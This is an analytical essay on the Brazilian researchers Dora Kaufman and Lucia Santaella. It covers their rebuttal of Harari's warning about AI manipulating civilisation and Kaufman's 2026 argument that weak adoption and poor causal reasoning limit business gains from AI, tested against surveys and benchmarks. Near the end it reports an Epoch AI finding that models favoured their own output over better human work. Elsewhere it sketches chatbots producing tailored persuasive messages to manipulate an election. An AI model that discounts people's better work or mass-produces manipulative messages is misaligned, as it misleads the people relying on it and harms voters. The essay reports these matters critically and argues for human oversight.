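Some of this tension probably comes from the two authors' different views on whether AI is intelligent. Rodrigues and Rodrigues quote Kaufman's 2022 book, in which she writes that AI today "is not intelligent" and is embedded in worlds shaped by humans, who determine what it does and how. Santaella argues in her 2023 book *A inteligência artificial é inteligente?* (Is Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?) that AI is intelligent because computers can now learn and make decisions from the information they receive. She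 considers this intelligence different from ours and lacking in imagination, creativity and emotion.

The essay Kaufman co-wrote describes a defensiveness that also seems present in her own book. It says that people protect their self-esteem by insisting that a tool works only because humans made and programmed it, which is very close to her reasoning in 2022. She may have changed her mind for a time, but in her 2025 essay for SSIR Brasil she again stressed that algorithms cannot know what their patterns mean. The passage about defensiveness seems closer to Santaella's thinking than to Kaufman's.

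### The dispute with Harari

In March 2023 the historian Yuval Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin warned in the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo that AI's new mastery of language could let it "hack and manipulate the operating system of civilization". Santaella and Kaufman called this sensationalist. They conceded that the warning might prove true in some unforeseeable future, but argued that for now AI lacked the autonomy it assumed. ChatGPT recombined texts that humans had written and did nothing until a user prompted it.

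This was a fair description of ChatGPT in early 2023, but it fits the AI agents of 2026 much less well. An agent receives a goal, then chooses and carries out the steps toward it, for example by searching the web, running code or sending emails. If a shop owner asks one to find a cheaper supplier and place an order, it might read dozens of pages, write to three companies, compare their replies and pay one of them. The owner writes one prompt and makes none of the decisions that follow. She could also set the agent to start whenever stock runs low, so the prompt behind an order might be months old.

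Santaella and Kaufman's objection still holds in that a person chose the goal and gave the agent access to the money, which matters for deciding who is responsible when an order goes wrong. But they treated the need for a user as evidence that AI lacks autonomy, and that inference no longer holds, because a system that needs a person to start it can then act for hours without one.

Santaella and Kaufman's reply to Harari also resembles the defence they criticise elsewhere in the essay. They see wounded pride in the claim that a tool has no agency because humans made it, but they answer Harari by pointing to the human texts ChatGPT was trained on and the human who uses it.

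The more plausible part of the warning from Harari and his co-authors does not require AI to have autonomy or goals of its own. A person who wants to manipulate an election can ask a chatbot for a thousand persuasive messages, each for a different kind of voter. Santaella and Kaufman accept most of the premises behind this scenario, since they describe the models as persuasive and expect people to use them to spread falsehoods on a larger scale. They disagree with Harari mainly about who would do the manipulating.

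## Her 2026 argument about business and the limits of language models

In 2026 Kaufman wrote several articles about AI in companies for the business newspaper Valor Econômico. The main one, *Barreiras reais para a adoção plena da IA* (Real Barriers to the Full Adoption of AI), appeared on 27 February. In it she argues that AI has changed so little in most companies because they adopt it badly and because language models cannot reason about cause and effect.

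### How companies adopt AI

Kaufman starts with a global survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. By her account, 88% of organisations use AI in some function, but about two thirds are still experimenting or running pilots. Only a third have introduced it in a way that matters to the business. She blames executives who treat AI as ordinary software, which a company buys, installs and leaves to the IT department. Because the business carries on as before, she argues, the results are mediocre, and people blame the technology.

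Her figures are accurate, with small qualifications. In *The state of AI in 2025*, Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) report answers from 1,993 people, 88% of whom said their organisations regularly used AI. Of those organisations, 32% were experimenting and 30% were running pilots, so "two thirds" is 62%. The other 38% had begun to expand AI across the organisation, but that need not mean it mattered much to the business. Profit would have been a better measure for her purpose. Only 39% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, and most of those put the share below 5%.

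McKinsey repeated the survey in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 44% of the organisations using AI were now expanding it across the enterprise. The share reporting any effect on profit was 37%, about the same as before, although 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive.

In April, Kaufman had offered an explanation for this gap. In *A IA não está entregando produtividade* (AI Is Not Delivering Productivity, 2026), she suggested that workers were keeping most of the gains by using generative AI without telling their employers. She admitted that she based this on observing the market and lacked solid empirical evidence.

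About 6% of respondents to McKinsey's new survey attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its value significant. Nearly three quarters of this group said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits Kaufman's diagnosis, but the group had only 92 people, who were judging their own organisations. These organisations also spent more on AI and had more committed leaders, so the survey can't show that the redesign produced the profit. McKinsey also sells advice on reorganising companies.

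Kaufman gives no Brazilian figure. Cetic.br's *Pesquisa TIC Empresas 2025* (2026), a telephone survey of 4,174 firms with ten or more workers, found that 17% used AI, up from 13% in 2024. Half of the large firms used it, but only 15% of the small ones. Firm size probably explains much of the gap between the 17% and McKinsey's 88%, since more than a third of the respondents in McKinsey's 2026 survey worked for organisations with revenue of at least a billion dollars.

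Of the Brazilian firms that used AI, 80% had bought ready-made systems. This fits Kaufman's argument, though a firm can buy a program and still reorganise around it. Only 30% of the firms that used AI, or about 5% of all firms, used it to generate language, the category closest to ChatGPT. These figures may not include employees who use a chatbot on their own initiative.

In June 2026, in *Liderança na era da IA* (Leadership in the Age of AI), Kaufman called AI adoption more a human challenge than a technological one. She cited a Prosci survey in which 63% of the difficulties in introducing AI came from human factors. Prosci sells change-management training, so it has an interest in that result.

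Brazilian manufacturers and mining companies put more emphasis on cost. Lopes and Bello (2025), in *From 2022 to 2024, percentage of industrial companies using Artificial Intelligence rises*, report figures from the national statistics office, IBGE, for companies with at least 100 workers. AI use among them rose from 16.9% in 2022 to 41.9% in 2024. Among those that used none of the advanced technologies in the survey, which included AI, cloud computing and robotics, 74.3% mentioned high costs and 60.6% mentioned a lack of qualified staff.

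### What a price cut has to do with causes

Kaufman's second explanation is that the models find correlations but not causes, a limit she had already ascribed to deep learning in 2018. She gives the example of a manager who asks, "If I reduce the price by 10%, what is the impact on the margin?" In her view, current AI generates answers from historical patterns and does not construct alternative scenarios based on cause and effect.

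Suppose a shop buys a product for 60 reais and sells 1,000 a month at 100 reais each, making a profit of 40,000 reais. If it cuts the price to 90, it earns 30 reais on each sale and must sell about 1,333 a month (40,000 ÷ 30) to make the same profit. Calculating that the margin falls from 40% of the price to 33% is simple arithmetic, but predicting whether a third more people would buy is hard.

The shop sold about 1,000 units in each month at full price and 1,500 in each month with a 10% discount, but every discount fell in December, when people buy presents. If the shop would have sold 1,400 in December anyway, the discount added only 100 sales, or about 7%.

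The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal reasoning, which *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) calls associational, interventional and counterfactual. The first concerns what tends to occur together, the second concerns what will happen if someone changes something, and the third concerns what would have happened if one thing had been different.

| Level | The shop's question | Units sold |
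|---|---|---|
| Association | How much did we sell in months when the price was 90? | 1,500 |
| Intervention | How much will we sell in March if we cut the price to 90? | About 1,070 |
| Counterfactual | How much would we have sold last December at 100? | 1,400 |

(The numbers are invented, and the March figure assumes that the discount again adds about 7%.)

A manager who relied on the association would expect a profit of 45,000 reais in March but would make about 32,000, less than if she had left the price alone. The December discount was a mistake too, because 1,400 sales at full price would have brought in 56,000 reais instead of 45,000.

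Kaufman's question is about an intervention in Pearl's classification, since the price cut is in the future. She comes closer to a counterfactual when she writes that managers reflect on their past decisions. The shop can test an intervention such as a March discount by cutting the price at half of its branches and comparing their sales with the rest. For the counterfactual about last December, it has to estimate the 1,400 from assumptions about how its customers behave, because it cannot rerun the month.

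No statistician could separate the effect of the discount from the effect of Christmas using these records alone. A good analyst would notice the problem and propose a trial. A language model might too, because the text it learned from includes many explanations of this mistake. Learning from correlations between words doesn't by itself prevent a model from learning to reason about causes, so whether it can do so has to be tested.

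### How current models do on causal problems

The most relevant test is probably a simulation of failing production systems. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a description of a system whose output had dropped, such as a greenhouse or a data centre. Each system had about 25 controls. Before recommending a repair, the agents could run 15 experiments, in which they either measured the system as it was or changed some controls and observed the result.

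The researchers assigned the causal role of each control at random, so general knowledge about greenhouses helped little. They also designed some systems so that correlations in the records suggested the opposite of the true effect, as when a shop discounts only in bad months and so records low prices alongside low sales. A recommendation passed if it achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement, and the agent also had to explain the causes mostly correctly.

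OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on both counts in 43% of the systems, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the openly available models stayed below 4%. When the records were misleading, GPT-6 Astra found a working repair 56% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with Kaufman's claim that AI merely answers from historical patterns.

When two independent causes each explained part of the loss, GPT-6 Astra repaired 6% of the systems and Claude Opus 5.5 repaired only 2%. Business problems often have several independent causes too. Sales may fall because a competitor cut its prices and deliveries were late in the same month, and addressing only one of these leaves part of the loss.

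Most models did much better when someone else had framed the question. In a second set of tasks, the agents answered specific causal questions and chose between possible actions. Claude Opus 5.5 got up to 94% of the main tasks right, compared with 49% when it had to guess without data on a larger set of similar tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 90%, though it almost never managed a repair. GPT-6 Astra, the best model at repairs, ranked only 13th of 17 here, so skill at one kind of causal problem doesn't guarantee skill at the other.

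Open-ended questions about alternative histories are harder to mark. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 of them, including what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. They checked whether each answer kept to the premise and supported every step from cause to effect. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62%. Some answers skipped steps, and others reverted to describing the real world.

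Another language model, GPT-5.4, produced these scores. It checked whether each answer stated its causal links clearly, not whether the links were true. Still, all six models supported their links less well in questions about history and society than in scientific ones, which is a problem for managers because their questions mostly concern people.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, also found models that did well on reasoning tests but were unreliable on counterfactual questions. They developed a way to check a model's causal reasoning without knowing the right answers. Using it to reject inconsistent answers improved results for several model families, so at least some of the weakness can be reduced without new training.

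Models can also be good at deciding what to test. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research and interpreted the results, while a separate program ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts, the model needed less than half as much computing power to make the same progress. AI research suits such a system unusually well, because its experiments run on computers and give quick results. A retailer who tests a price, by contrast, has to wait for customers and may lose some.

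### World models and whose common sense they contain

Kaufman sees a possible way forward in world models, which are systems that use an internal representation of how their surroundings work to predict the results of actions. She says they would learn by observing the world directly, as a child does, and could try out an action "mentally" before taking it. Language models, by contrast, predict words without understanding the world those words describe. She attributes this to their lack of physical experience, flexibility, intentions and understanding of social life.

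One experiment gives her some support, because its model learned to predict orbits without learning the simple rule behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer on the orbits of simulated planets until it could predict their positions accurately, then adapted it to calculate the forces acting on the planets. The forces it calculated did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the law they implied changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

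Researchers have also built world models of the kind she describes. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They then used less than 62 hours of footage of a robot arm to teach the network how the arm's movements change a scene. To move a cup, the system predicts the result of many possible movements, then makes the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal.

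The second stage matters for Kaufman's argument because watching videos is a form of association, and the system also needed a record of actions and their results before it could plan. A system that had only watched shops would make the same mistake about December as one that had only read their accounts. Knowing how cups move wouldn't help it predict how customers respond to a discount either. Kaufman treats causal reasoning and physical experience almost as one missing ability, but her price question requires causal reasoning and has little to do with physical experience.

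She has two doubts of her own about world models. The first is about whose "common sense" they would contain, since people of different cultures, classes and generations see the world differently. This could affect even a price forecast. Many Brazilians pay for a refrigerator in monthly instalments and may care more about the size of each payment than about the total. A model trained mainly on data from countries where people pay all at once could predict their behaviour wrongly.

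Her second doubt is whether managers could trust a simulation whose assumptions may be even more obscure than those of today's models. They could test it on small decisions first, for example by comparing its forecast for a discount with sales in a few branches. But Kaufman asks specifically about highly unusual events, and such tests would not show how the simulation performs in a pandemic or a sudden currency crisis. Managers would probably want a simulation most in those situations, when past experience is least useful.

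### Reliability at work and responsibility for decisions

Kaufman, who calls language models "convincing simulacra" of human understanding, could reply that success on tests doesn't show understanding. The planetary experiment shows that this difference can matter in practice, because a system that predicts well under familiar conditions without having the right explanation can fail when conditions change. But she also claims that current AI doesn't work through alternatives using cause and effect. Tests can refute that claim, and the ACED results largely do, at least for the best models.

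Her remark that AI often gives inconsistent and unreliable results is better supported. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and marked the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On average, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82% of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to stick with their first attempts, had trouble identifying the main findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two of Anthropic's models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

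Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of the model. This is a very large improvement in 13 months, but a client would still have to reject more than half of the projects.

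Better models have so far done little for company profits. Agents improved greatly between McKinsey's two surveys, yet the share of respondents who saw any effect on profit did not grow. If the models' weaknesses were the main obstacle, one would expect at least some increase. Poor adoption, Kaufman's first explanation, therefore looks stronger than her second, though companies may need more time to use better models well.

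Whatever the models can do, Kaufman still holds her 2021 view that a person must make the final decision. A doctor has an ethical duty to the patient and bears the final responsibility. The same applies to a manager when an AI system advises dropping a product or restructuring a team. Even if he trusts the system, he has to validate its advice, because it may have missed something about the situation that would change the decision.

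Opacity makes this harder, as Kaufman had argued before ChatGPT. A language model can at least state reasons. *METER* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in texts, includes a question about a procedure to open a blocked artery. The expected answer is that the procedure clears the blockage, which restores blood flow. A model that writes out such a causal chain may have reached its recommendation in some other way, but the doctor can still check whether each step is true and applies to her patient.

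The shop's manager can do the same. If an AI system recommends a March discount because earlier discounts raised sales by half, she can ask when those discounts ran. She needs to know something about her business and about cause and effect, but nothing about the model's weights.

A retailer that lets AI set thousands of prices a day, however, does not have time to check the reasons for each one. In June Kaufman wrote that AI requires permanent human supervision, and proposed training employees to provide it at every stage. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the organisations earning most from AI were more likely than others to have decided how and when a person must check its output. Setting such rules is more realistic for the retailer than supervising every stage. It could let the system change most prices by a few per cent and require a manager's approval for anything larger.
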